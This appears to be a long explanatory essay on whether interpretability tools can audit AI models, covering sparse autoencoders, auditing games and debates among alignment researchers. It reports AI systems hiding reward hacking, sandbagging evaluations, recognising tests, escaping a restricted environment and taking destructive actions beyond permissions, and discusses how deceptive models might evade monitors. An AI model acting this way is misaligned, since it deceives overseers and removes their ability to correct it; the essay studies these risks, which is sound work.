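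Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI went further with language models. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), they trained small models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. For simple tasks, such as closing quoted text in a Python program with the right kind of quotation mark, they could isolate a small circuit and explain how it worked. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar prediction error.

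However, the sparse models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Filan was right that training can make a network much easier to understand, but so far this has replaced labor with extra computation, at least as much as in Shah's hypothetical figure.

### Letting models do the explaining

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, tried to remove the human labor. They used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons in the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. For each neuron:

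1. GPT-4 reads passages of text marked with how strongly the neuron responded to each token, and writes a short explanation, such as "words related to cars".
2. GPT-4 receives the explanation without the activations, and predicts how strongly the neuron will respond to each token in other passages.
3. A program compares the predictions with the neuron's actual activations and computes a score, which is 1 if they match perfectly.

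Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, received an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and most explanations scored poorly. Although the method greatly reduced the labor of explaining neurons, its explanations were worse for larger models.

A high score may not mean much either. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked whether neurons responded to all the inputs their explanations covered and to no others. They also altered the neurons' activations to see whether the model's behavior changed as the explanations implied. Even GPT-4's most confident explanations had high error rates, and altering the activations had little or none of the expected effect.

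The cost of labelling features has since fallen sharply. Juang, Paulo and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Automated Interpretability for Sparse Autoencoder Features*, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of the small model GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with an openly available language model, or less than a tenth of a cent each. Earlier methods would have cost around $200,000. A thousandfold saving over human labor is therefore realistic for labels. But a label such as "words related to cars" is the language-model counterpart of a feature visualization, and 1.5 million labels are still not the pseudocode Filan asked for.

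IAIFI, an institute for research on AI and physics in which MIT takes part, describes a system called MIPS that turns a trained network into a Python program without any human interpretation. MIPS succeeded on 32 of 62 small tasks, such as adding binary numbers. GPT-4 could not write a correct program for some of those 32. Researchers can check a program MIPS produces by running it on new inputs. But the networks were tiny, and each had learned a task that a short program can solve, so MIPS offers little evidence about networks whose algorithm would fill millions of lines.

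Other researchers have used language models as agents that run their own experiments. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) gave one tools for studying the units of vision models. It could find photographs that activate a unit, edit them and see whether the activation changed, as a person might remove the eyes from a picture of a dog to test whether a unit responds to eyes or fur. To check the agent, the researchers also gave it artificial units built to detect something specific. Its descriptions were about as good as those of human experts.

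The artificial units were useful because the researchers knew the right answers, just as Goworek and colleagues knew the rules of the games they tested GPT-6 Astra on. Nobody has such answers for a leading language model, so people have to test an explanation by what it predicts. If they leave the testing to another model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, they have to trust that model too. In 2020 Filan had ruled out using one machine learning system to interpret another unless people had already made the interpreting system transparent.

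### Millions of features, and the ones still missing

Sparse autoencoders seemed to offer a better starting point than single neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) applied them to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, training three autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Many of the features were easy to recognize, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge that activated on the bridge's name in several languages and on photographs of it. Others concerned deception, flattery and errors in code. When the researchers strengthened the bridge feature, the model began generating statements that it was the bridge.

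This was strong evidence that the method works on a large model. It also made the scale of the task clearer. About 65 percent of the features in the largest autoencoder never activated, which left around 12 million. Spending one minute on each would take a person about 100 years of full-time work, and these features came from only one layer.

Many features were also missing. The model could name every borough of London, but the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60 percent of them. The researchers found that an autoencoder is much more likely to have a feature for a concept that appears often in the training data. They estimated that an autoencoder would need around a billion working features to find a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. This is bad for auditing, because dangerous behavior that occurs only in unusual situations may depend on concepts that are rare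 in ordinary text.

Anthropic acknowledged that finding all the features with this method would take far more computation than training the model had. Shah had expected understanding a model to take more resources than training it because of the human labor involved, but finding features requires almost no labor and could still take more resources than training. Labeling the features more efficiently does not reduce the computation needed to find them.

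### Two laboratories draw different conclusions

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, reported in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* that sparse autoencoders had done badly on a practical test. Shah, who by then worked there, was one of the researchers. They tried to detect whether a user had harmful intentions, including when the user disguised the request in ways that did not appear in the training examples. If an autoencoder had found the concepts a model really uses, a detector built from a few of its features should have handled the new disguises especially well. But it did worse than a simple linear probe on the model's raw activations, which takes much less compute.

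The team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but still thought they could help people discover things they were not looking for. A probe cannot do this because someone has to choose in advance what it should detect. The test therefore shows that an autoencoder is a poor choice for finding a known problem, but it is weaker evidence about finding the unknown problems that Olah wanted audits to catch.

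A month later, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei described a race between understanding models and making them more capable, and argued for more work on interpretability. Recent progress had convinced him that the field was on the right track and might succeed within five to ten years, but he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He compared the goal to a brain scan that would reveal a model's problems, and set Anthropic a target of reaching the point by 2027 where interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems". He estimated that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, of which researchers had found a small fraction.

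Amodei's argument depends on time more than money. A company that spends billions of dollars on a model could afford to spend a large share of that on understanding it, but the work would be of little use if it took five years and the company replaced the model within one. Shah's ratio leaves out time, because it treats ten people working for one year the same as one person working for ten.

In December 2025, DeepMind's team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) that it had moved away from trying to reverse engineer models completely because progress had been disappointing. The team now chose problems that mattered for making AGI safe and measured its progress on tasks with a clear result. It tried the simplest methods first, such as asking the model a question or training a probe, and used more elaborate ones only if those weren't enough.

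This is close to what Shah recommended in 2020. He told Filan that insights gained along the way could be useful even if full understanding took too much work. For example, researchers could study small models in detail to test whether a kind of training produces dangerous reasoning, or use what they learned to improve other safety methods. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review by researchers from many institutions, likewise describes understanding as a means to concrete scientific and engineering goals.

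The evidence so far supports Shah's view of the plan he and Filan were discussing. No developer has turned a leading model into pseudocode before releasing it, and even Amodei's target for 2027 falls well short of that. It is still unclear whether the labor needed to understand a model must grow faster than the model's size, because researchers have changed their methods too often for anyone to compare small and large models by the same standard.

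Some researchers still pursue the larger goal. In *Returning to ARC*, the executive director of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, describes a plan to find mechanistic explanations of how networks behave and use them to detect and correct misalignment, calling it "an ambitious bet". Unlike Filan's approach, the center's does not require explanations that a person can read. A computer would use them to estimate how a network will behave, which would remove the human labor from Shah's calculation but leave the cost of the computation.

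## Whether partial transparency protects against a deceptive system

If developers understand only part of a model, how much that helps depends on what the rest might be doing. There is no particular reason to expect ordinary mistakes to be concentrated in the parts nobody has examined, but a deceptive system's misbehavior might be, because testing removes only the misbehavior that people notice. Alignment researchers already disagreed, before Hubinger set out Olah's case, about whether a tool that catches most problems would protect anyone from such a system.

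### Why a dangerous model should leave traces

Christiano discussed the question in an essay dated February 1, 2018. He focused on worst cases because a powerful system that performs well on average may still do irreversible damage if it fails badly even once. He thought such failures were one of the most likely reasons people might be unable to align systems built with existing machine learning methods. He considered three ways of dealing with them, writing as an outsider to all three.

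Adversarial training uses a second system to search for inputs that make the model fail, and developers train the model on those inputs. The search will probably miss some failures, however long it runs. Christiano imagined that finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds, so the 25th would take about a year and the 30th about 34 years. The outside world is complicated enough to produce failures that no search would reach. Verification tries to prove that no input leads to bad behavior, which requires a precise definition of bad behavior that nobody has.

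The third approach Christiano discussed was transparency, and his examples were the feature visualizations of Olah's team and the earlier class pictures by Simonyan and colleagues. He explained the idea with a story that he admitted was weird. Aliens simulate human evolution to produce a mathematician, then take some people out of the simulation and give them alien math problems. The people solve every problem, so the aliens conclude that they always will. If the aliens could look inside the people's heads, they might discover that the people work only because they believe they will die otherwise, and that they would act very differently if they saw a chance to escape.

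Christiano was mainly interested in what he called malign failures, in which a model uses its intelligence to do something actively bad, rather than benign failures, which are more like blunders. He admitted that the distinction is not always clear, since a system that guesses people's preferences slightly wrong and then searches hard for the plan that best fits its guess can do great harm.

He thought transparency was much more likely to work against malign failures. Gradient descent makes a model intelligent only by improving its performance on the training data, so a part of the model that does nothing there cannot become intelligent. A malign failure requires intelligence, so it must use parts that are active during training, even if they do nothing harmful then. People could look for such failures by studying how the model handles the training data, which seems more feasible than analyzing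 everything the model might ever do.

Shah at first took this to mean that a model would not behave intelligently outside its training data. He was not confident that this was true, especially for general intelligence. Christiano replied that he was not assuming this and was claiming only that whatever intelligence a model has must have done something useful in training.

Under this argument, people know where to look, but what they find there may be ambiguous. For example, they can't tell from a coin detector in a CoinRun agent whether the agent is pursuing the coin or the end of the level. Similarly, an ability to plan would be active in both trustworthy and deceptive models. Christiano called the whole discussion "extremely subtle" and thought people could easily go wrong unless they were more precise.

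### Overseers, corrections and guarantees

Christiano also thought that deeply understanding a model's reasoning probably requires being much smarter than the model. No unaided person could do this for a system that outperforms people, so he wanted an amplified overseer, a person helped by many AI assistants, who would remain more capable than each model throughout training. Olah's team was in roughly that position with InceptionV1. Christiano concluded that research on models whose tasks people can also do might remain relevant as AI improved. This gives work on image classifiers a purpose even if no person could ever understand a superhuman model, but it depends on amplification, which was mostly a hope in 2018.

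Developers who find a dangerous tendency could try to remove it by constructing situations that would trigger it and training the model on them. Christiano warned that this puts far more strain on the transparency tools, because after many rounds the only failures left may be those the developers can't understand. He would have used the method only if he had a great deal of faith in the tools. Otherwise, he thought developers who found even one potential catastrophe should treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

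Shah objected that transparency adds safety without guaranteeing it, because people probably cannot be sure that their tools reveal every possible failure in a form they understand. He had a similar complaint about adversarial training, where developers have to find every way a system could fail, since missing one is enough to allow a failure. He was still excited about transparency research because it would prevent some failures, but he saw no reason to expect a strong argument that it would prevent all of them.

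Christiano needed a solution to the worst-case problem, not just extra safety. He wrote that if nobody can solve it, even with an overseer who recognizes malign failures, people should seriously question whether they can align machine learning systems at all. He hoped that the three methods would make up for one another's weaknesses, and had not found a convincing reason to think any of them was bound to fail.

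### Pace's prison

Pace raised a harsher objection in 2019, in response to the exchange between Arnold and Shah under evhub's post. Shah thought better understanding of AI was good on balance, but Pace argued that it may help people make a system useful without helping them make it secure.

Most technology built slightly wrong does something stupid or stops working. Pace thought AGI would be different, because a system that is not quite what its developers wanted may be working hard toward something else. He compared it to a bridge that looks for its own weak points, hides them from the engineers until it can collapse all at once, and then destroys all the other bridges. As he understood it, Google had faced a milder version of the problem when people tried to manipulate its search rankings. Its search engineers had started as experts in computer networks and had to become experts in security.

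His main example was a prison where the staff give prisoners work to do. Suppose the staff start watching office block 17 and reward or punish the prisoners for what they do there. The staff get more useful work from that block, but prisoners who had planned to dig a tunnel there will dig it in block 18 instead, so the staff are no safer.

Developers can already see every weight in a neural network, but Pace was concerned with the level at which they understood it. If there was a level at which they did not understand the model's reasoning, he thought adversarial reasoning might have moved there.

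In his newsletter summary of the argument, Shah described two ways this could happen. If the tools detect only some kinds of bad reasoning, an adversarial system can confine its bad reasoning to the kinds they miss. Developers may also use the tools during training, and so select models whose bad reasoning the tools miss, even if those models are not adversarial. Shah added this second possibility himself, and it is close to Christiano's warning about repeated correction.

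The prison example leaves out this second possibility and assumes a good deal about the first. Prisoners want to escape before anyone starts watching them and can see where the guards are, whereas a model early in training may have no plan to hide and no information about what its developers can read. Pace was working out one perspective rather than giving a complete verdict, and he wrote that the particular research Arnold had been worried about seemed mostly very helpful to him as a layman.

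### Not building the adversary

Shah agreed that anyone facing a powerful adversarial system needs security, but he thought people could avoid building one. He preferred to make sure that AI systems try to do what people want, so that they never become adversaries. If that failed, people could keep the systems from becoming too powerful or not build them. He thought it strange to build a hostile, very powerful system and then try to secure it, and saw doing so as a last resort.

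If developers use a transparency tool to catch adversarial tendencies before they grow strong, nothing is working hard against the tool yet. Shah still wanted very low rates of failure, because a problem the tool misses by chance may develop into an adversary that is difficult to correct, but he did not expect the tool to defeat a superior opponent. He said that his whole reply depended on AI improving continuously, and that he would be much less optimistic if he came to expect a sudden jump.

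Olah's case fits this reply well. Hubinger had excluded models that try to deceive the tools, and Olah wanted audits throughout development, when a model might have learned a dangerous proxy but could not yet conceal it. Pace had therefore described a limit that Olah's side had already conceded, though it was a major one because it excluded the kind of system that many people in the debate feared most.

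Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, responded that MIRI did not want to outwit an AI either. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who had written that the first line of defense should be an AI that does not want to hurt anyone. Yudkowsky thought that security against a superintelligence was impossible, and that an AI looking for a way around its developers was a failed design, even if they expected it to find none. He compared a system that would do harm if it were all-powerful to a space probe that would crash if all the other planets lined up, which has a bug even if they never do.

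Shah answered that he had never thought otherwise, and that everyone involved was trying to avoid powerful adversaries. They disagreed about how hard that is. Bensinger explained that Yudkowsky considered it most of the alignment problem, because a system that searches very widely for solutions will find strange and extreme ones unless its developers have thought of everything. Yudkowsky also wanted an approach that would still work if a system's abilities grew much faster than anyone intended. Shah thought this would be good to have but would take a lot more time and effort, which people might not have. He hoped that AI systems would first fail in noticeable, survivable ways, so that developers would learn which possibilities they had overlooked.

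### How much an imperfect tool helps

A made-up example shows what is at stake. Suppose that a developer could release any of 1,000 candidate models, that 100 of them are dangerous, and that the developer discards every model a transparency tool flags. If p is the share of dangerous models at the start and c is the share of those that the tool catches, and the tool never flags a safe model, then

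share still dangerous = p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

If 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, a tool that catches 90 of them leaves 10 among the remaining 910, or about 1.1 percent. If the dangerous models are hard to detect and the tool catches only 20, 80 remain among 980, or about 8.2 percent.

The tool lowers the risk in both cases, so it is useful even if Pace is right. The harm comes from trusting it too much. A developer who had tested the tool on flaws that were not hidden would expect the first result. If the second were true, they would be taking more than seven times the risk they had accepted.

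False alarms make the tool harder to use. If it also flagged 5 percent of the 900 safe models, 45 of the 135 flagged models would be safe in the first case and 45 of 65 in the second. In the second case, developers might reasonably stop trusting the tool.

Correcting the flagged models can also be worse than discarding them. Suppose the tool catches 90 dangerous models, and the developer trains each one until the tool no longer flags it. If this makes 60 safe but only teaches the other 30 to pass, 40 of the 1,000 models would be dangerous, including the 10 that the tool missed. That is 4 percent, compared with 1.1 percent for discarding, and the tool would flag none of the 40.

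### Planted flaws in an image classifier

Researchers need models with known flaws to measure how much a tool catches. Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 flaws in an image classifier and tested whether pictures generated from the network helped people find them (*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, 2023). Each flaw linked a trigger to a wrong label. For example, the classifier usually labeled an image a bullfrog if it contained a smiley-face sticker, and sometimes labeled a photograph a cicada if it contained a fork. Other triggers changed the style of the whole image, such as by making it resemble jelly beans or elephant skin.

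The researchers compared nine methods, four of which were versions of feature visualization. For each method, 100 people looked at pictures for every flaw and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. On average, people using any single method picked the right trigger no more than half the time, and no method helped with the triggers that changed the style of the whole image.

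Feature visualization had mixed results. Versions that adjusted an image's frequency components, as Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had done, gave no compelling evidence of success. But one of the best of the nine methods was a version that used a small auxiliary network to visualize the classifier's output for the affected class. Visualizing the classifier's internal units helped less than visualizing its output. Casper and colleagues thought this was probably because many units together recognize a trigger, and because the units they examined also respond to many unrelated features.

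Sixteen other tools, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a decision, did worse on an easier task. The researchers gave these tools images that already contained the trigger, and most still had difficulty outperforming a program that only marks edges.

The test was easy in some ways. Nothing was concealing the flaws, planted flaws tend to be unusually strong associations, and the researchers produced their pictures knowing which class the flaw affected, which an auditor of a real classifier with 1,000 classes would not know. But the participants were not specialists, and an expert who could run further experiments might do much better. Participants scored best when they saw the pictures from all nine methods together, though the difference was not statistically significant. That supports using several tools at once, and it suggests that in 2023 feature visualization alone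 was not close to catching 90 out of 100 problems, even when nothing was concealing them.

### Auditing games with language models

Later researchers applied the auditing game of Olah's team to language models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it.

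That is encouraging for auditing, but the count does not show how much interpretability contributed. The same project introduced a technique that needs no access to a model's internals. The auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which may reveal things the model has learned to keep out of its answers.

Auditors did worse in a game at the UK AI Security Institute. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during an evaluation and so appears less dangerous than it is. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging. The other team had 160 person-hours to identify them, and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes on the models' activations. It identified one of the sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly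 accused all three of the harmless ones.

The probes did better than the other methods. They correctly indicated deception in a sandbagging model on many tests, but they also raised false alarms, and the team had trouble deciding which results to trust. In a second round, with 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, the team got two out of five models right, still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

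One effective defense was to train a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a question from the evaluation, which restored its full performance. But the same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at identifying the models that had been doing it.

The game shows that people can train models to defeat detectors, including some that read the models' internal activity. Taylor and colleagues pointed out that models deliberately trained to sandbag may be harder to catch than models that develop sandbagging by accident. The game also involved only one team of auditors and a few models, which is too little to estimate a general detection rate.

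*AuditBench* was an attempt to get a larger sample. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some flattered the user, some favored Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to the behavior when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses about the model's behavior in each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

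With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best additional tools only changed how the agent questioned the model. Removing the usual chat format and having the model continue many pieces of raw text raised the rate to 58.0 percent. Having the model write the user's messages gave 53.2 percent, and forcing it to begin its answers with chosen words gave 51.6 percent. In all three cases, a second AI system wrote a varied set of prompts for the agent, and without those prompts the techniques did not improve the success rate.

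Tools that read or changed the models' internal activity did less well, and their effect depended on how the researchers had trained the models. The table gives the average change for five such tools, compared with conversation alone.

| How the model learned the behavior | Training against admitting it | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| From documents describing it | Weaker | +6.7 points |
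| From example conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| From documents describing it | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| From example conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

The average includes one tool that made results worse everywhere. It pushed a model's activations toward honesty, which often produced confessions to faults the model did not have, and these misled the agent. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model, though they helped in particular cases. With one group of models that were skeptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behavior in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder. But several other tools raised this to 14 or 15.

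The pattern in the table is what Pace would have predicted, because the internal tools helped only with the models that were easiest to audit. But it doesn't quite show that the bad reasoning had moved somewhere else, because sometimes the tool revealed the right clue and the agent failed to use it. For example, in models that cheated on programming problems by writing answers to fit the tests, the autoencoder showed features for their input and output formats, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a better investigator might get more from the same information.

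Probes of a model's internals were the more promising method in the sandbagging game, while questioning the model worked best in *AuditBench*. A likely reason is that the behaviors in *AuditBench* appear in what the models write, so an agent that asks the right question will see them. A deliberately wrong answer can look exactly like an honest mistake, so the text may not reveal it. Deceptive alignment would resemble sandbagging in this respect, at least until the model acted on its real goal.

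None of these models was deceptive in the full sense. Researchers had trained them to have a habit and keep quiet about it, but the models had not worked out on their own that hiding it would serve some goal. *AuditBench* also notes that such narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, so a tendency that developed gradually throughout training could be harder to find.

### Nanda's change of mind

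In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, rejected an argument he used to believe. The argument was that a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its thoughts, so only interpretability can provide a reliable check. Nanda agreed that testing behavior has serious flaws, but he thought people were holding it to a strict standard that they didn't apply to interpretability.

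Some of his reasons were familiar from the work on sparse autoencoders. The tools miss features and introduce errors, and researchers have no known right answer to check the results against. He also thought that models contain some clean structure and a long tail of special cases and partly learned patterns. He guessed that important abilities such as deception belong to the clean part, but was not sure. A capable system might also learn to arrange its computation so that the tools cannot read it.

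Nanda was most pessimistic about proving that something is absent. An auditor learns something important by finding a mechanism for deception, but failing to find one may only mean that the auditor missed it. He did not know whether understanding 90, 99 or even 99.99 percent of a model would be enough to rule one out.

One commenter suggested that if people understood 99.9 percent of a model, they could get around this by running only that part and leaving out the rest. This is close to Filan's proposal that developers deploy the reconstructed network instead of the original. Another commenter replied that, as far as they knew, no explanation had accounted for more than about 20 to 50 percent of the small part of a model it was meant to explain. Nanda doubted the idea even in principle, because a reconstruction can carry over things nobody has understood, for instance in the exact strengths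 of its features, and many pieces that make sense separately may do something unexpected together. But he said his main concern was whether anyone could understand 99.9 percent of a model.

Another reply valued internal evidence more because companies put far more effort into making their models sound friendly than researchers put into the models they build for experiments. A commercial model's words may therefore be less reliable, relative to its internals, than experiments suggest. That would be a reason not to read too much into the success of questioning in *AuditBench*. Internal evidence would keep this advantage only as long as companies did not also train their models' internals to look good.

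Nanda still wanted interpretability as one layer of protection among several. A tool that is no more accurate than the others can still be worth having if it makes different mistakes. In the example with 1,000 models, if a second method catches half of the dangerous models that the first one misses, 5 remain among 905, or about 0.6 percent. If both methods miss the same ten models, the second adds nothing. A deceptive system is a hard case because it would have a motive to evade both methods if it knew about them.

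He expected layers like these to help mainly with the first very powerful systems, before superintelligence. He did not think any current line of research would lead to highly reliable checks of either the behavior or the internals of a system far smarter than people, though he did not feel able to predict what future AI researchers might discover. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, he called himself "a big convert to probes", a simple and boring technique that works. He said that if people get the early stages right, they can be fairly confident that a system is not sabotaging them.

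Nanda's position is close to the one Shah took in his replies to Christiano and Pace. Both thought that transparency adds safety but guarantees nothing, and that it is most useful before a system becomes a serious adversary. By 2025 Nanda could support this with years of results from the tools.

### What developers found inside their own models

By 2026, Anthropic was reporting inspections of its models' internals in its system cards, the documents that describe how it tested a new model. For Claude Mythos Preview, it monitored internal activations on a large scale across records of the model's reinforcement learning, and studied the representations behind destructive actions. This is fairly close to the auditing throughout development that Olah had asked for.

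An earlier version of Mythos Preview escaped from a restricted environment and then published details of how it had done so. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic's tools found features related to concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion when earlier versions took actions like this. Anthropic wrote that the later Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive.

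This kind of evidence bears on Christiano's distinction. When a model deletes something it should have left alone, its behavior may not show whether it misunderstood its permissions or knowingly exceeded them. Internal evidence can help separate the two, and here it suggested that the model had not made an innocent mistake. But people had already found the problem from the model's behavior, and the tools helped them explain it. The model was also pursuing the user's goal, not a secret one of its own. Recognizing the model's awareness did not remove the behavior, which was still present in the model that the card describes.

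The inspections were more useful for checking the tests themselves. A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better than it does in ordinary use. A deceptively aligned model would do this, though a harmless one might too. Claude Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from ordinary use without saying so. Researchers at Anthropic suppressed the internal representations involved and reran the tests. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that this modestly increased some kinds of misbehavior. He agreed with Anthropic that the effect was not yet distorting the results much, but predicted that later models would get better at recognizing tests and say so less often.

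The effect was larger in Mythos Preview. Anthropic asked that model to compare a draft of its own alignment assessment with the company's internal discussions, and printed the answer in the card. The model listed three issues as having received the most attention, including that suppressing its awareness of being tested increased deceptive behavior more than in other recent models. Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 appeared largely able to distinguish tests from real use in its internal representations, but that this had so far had only modest effects on its behavior.

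These experiments can reveal what no amount of ordinary testing would, because a model that recognizes ordinary tests will also recognize any that are added. They did not require anyone to understand the whole model. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December 2025 talk, Nanda cited earlier work of this kind on a Claude Sonnet model, in which simply adjusting the activations worked better than more complex methods.

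However, Anthropic was examining its own models. The referees of an auditing game know the right answers in advance, but nobody outside the company did in this case. The method is also limited to suppressing representations that researchers have found. A language model may have other ways of recognizing a test, just as the edited CoinRun agent still had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

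## Whether trained networks were the wrong place to start

All the tools described so far work on networks that are already trained. A more basic objection is that developers should build systems they understand from the outset, instead of trying to understand them afterwards. Pace came close to this objection in a comment under evhub's post. He thought it would be incredibly useful to turn a network into code the size of the Linux kernel, but pointed out that it is typically very hard to secure a codebase you are handed with no security built in.

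Christiano and MIRI had long disagreed about a similar question. Christiano wanted to align "messy" AGI, the kind that gradient descent or brute-force search might produce, while MIRI's leaders preferred to develop "principled" AGI from theories resembling probability theory. AI Impacts reported that Christiano also cared more about making aligned systems that could compete with unaligned ones, and that MIRI was more willing to settle for a system with very narrow abilities. A readable design that performs much worse than a neural network would therefore fail Christiano's standard but might still meet MIRI's.

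### MIRI's agenda for machine learning

MIRI had also tried starting from machine learning. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, set out eight research problems. The group's workshop slides, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2016), gave the assumptions behind them, which were that future AI might be substantially similar to the machine learning systems of the day and that AGI might come soon. The agenda overlaps a fair amount with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei and Olah had led, and MIRI explained how the two were related.

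Taylor and colleagues illustrated one of the eight problems with an old parable about a network that the US Army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks came from a sunny day and all those of American tanks from a cloudy one, so the network learned to measure brightness. Someone inspecting the network might discover this afterwards, much as Google's researchers discovered arms attached to the dumbbells in their network's images. Taylor and colleagues instead wanted a classifier that would recognize that its examples fit both tank type and brightness, and ask which was meant.

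Active learning, an existing technique, does this in simple cases. The system keeps every hypothesis that fits its data and looks for a photograph on which they disagree:

| Photograph | If brightness decides | If the type of tank decides |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet tank, sunny (in the data) | Soviet | Soviet |
| American tank, cloudy (in the data) | American | American |
| American tank, sunny (not in the data) | Soviet | American |

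A person labels the third photograph at the system's request, and the label eliminates the brightness hypothesis without anyone having to look inside the network. However, this works only if the system had both hypotheses to begin with, and the methods of the time usually assumed either a very simple set of hypotheses or new data that resembled the old. Taylor and colleagues thought that people working with more complex learners might need "more transparent hypothesis spaces", which would let them read the candidate hypotheses while the system was still choosing among them.

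The agenda took the same approach to deception. A system that understands its programmers may realize that they would repair its objective if they knew it was faulty. It then has an incentive to hide the fault, because it is unlikely to achieve its current objective after the repair. Taylor and colleagues wanted to find ways to design and train systems without this incentive, so that developers would not have to rely on catching the deception.

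### Taylor's lack of progress

Jessica Taylor officially led the work on the agenda. By October 2017 she had explained in *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* that the work had gone slowly and that she had mostly done other things. In retrospect, her work on the problem in the tank parable seemed to her like a dead end, though she was not highly confident of that. She and her colleagues understood many of the other problems slightly better than before, but still only vaguely.

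Taylor thought the main reason was the difficulty of the problems. She had chosen them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable, but she had no strong intuition that she could make progress. MIRI's older research on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner should think and decide, had gone better, partly because people could recognize a good solution. For example, they could ask how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved, and then find a method that does so. For some problems on the new agenda, Taylor was not sure that any mathematical statement captured what a solution would be. She came to think that the essential problems in AI safety are philosophically hard, meaning that people's present concepts are too confused to formalize.

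Pace had linked this post to contrast Olah's progress on making machine learning understandable with Taylor's lack of it. But the post is about theoretical problems in specifying goals and avoiding side effects, not about interpreting trained networks, and Taylor wrote that she strongly preferred theory to experiments. Her experience is therefore no reason to expect Olah's approach to stall. It is better evidence of how difficult the theoretical alternative was, since it was hard even to state on paper what a safe learning system should do.

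### New foundations

In MIRI's November 2018 update, Nate Soares, who ran the organization, described a more radical plan: replacing gradient descent with a new optimization method "designed for transparency and alignability from the get-go". Soares thought that even major progress on making current systems robust would leave AGI built on similar principles too opaque to align in practice. He was contrasting the plan with robustness research, not with interpretability, and Olah's team was trying to reduce the opacity he objected to.

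Soares also argued that people can reach AGI without understanding what they are doing. Evolution selected for the spread of genes and produced brains that pursue other things, including video games and ice cream, even when that means having fewer children. Gradient descent might likewise produce a system whose goals differ from those its developers trained it for. Soares suspected that even researchers who cared a lot about safety could not yet prevent this, because concepts such as "optimization" and "aiming" were not precise enough. He called the work of improving these concepts "deconfusion".

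He did not expect the new methods to compete with machine learning, and said that they would not be sorting pictures of cats from other pictures anytime soon. He compared one possible kind of success to interval arithmetic, in which a computer works with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single rounded number. For example, if x lies between 1.9 and 2.1, then

√x lies in [1.37, 1.45]

This is no faster than ordinary arithmetic, but the answer comes with a margin of error. Someone who gets only the number 1.41 from an ordinary program would have to study the program and its inputs to find out how far off that number might be.

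One commenter on the update doubted that a new foundation would help much, because any model that can recognize cats or judge Go positions would be complicated. The commenter imagined a model made of reusable parts, each about the size of a human thought and with few connections to the others, but guessed that people still wouldn't understand it after training. OpenAI's later work on weight-sparse transformers, which also have few connections, showed that this guess was too pessimistic for simple tasks. But these transformers take a lot of compute, and they are still trained by gradient descent, so they are a compromise between MIRI's plan and ordinary training.

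Olah hoped that studying trained networks would lead to designs that people understand. His best example so far was a project on checkerboard patterns in computer-generated images. Researchers traced the patterns to the way networks enlarged an image, and removed them by enlarging it differently. Olah was struck that this success was less about improving a benchmark score than about getting models to do what people intended. The example is small, but it shows that studying trained networks can change how people build them.

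### Knowing what to look for

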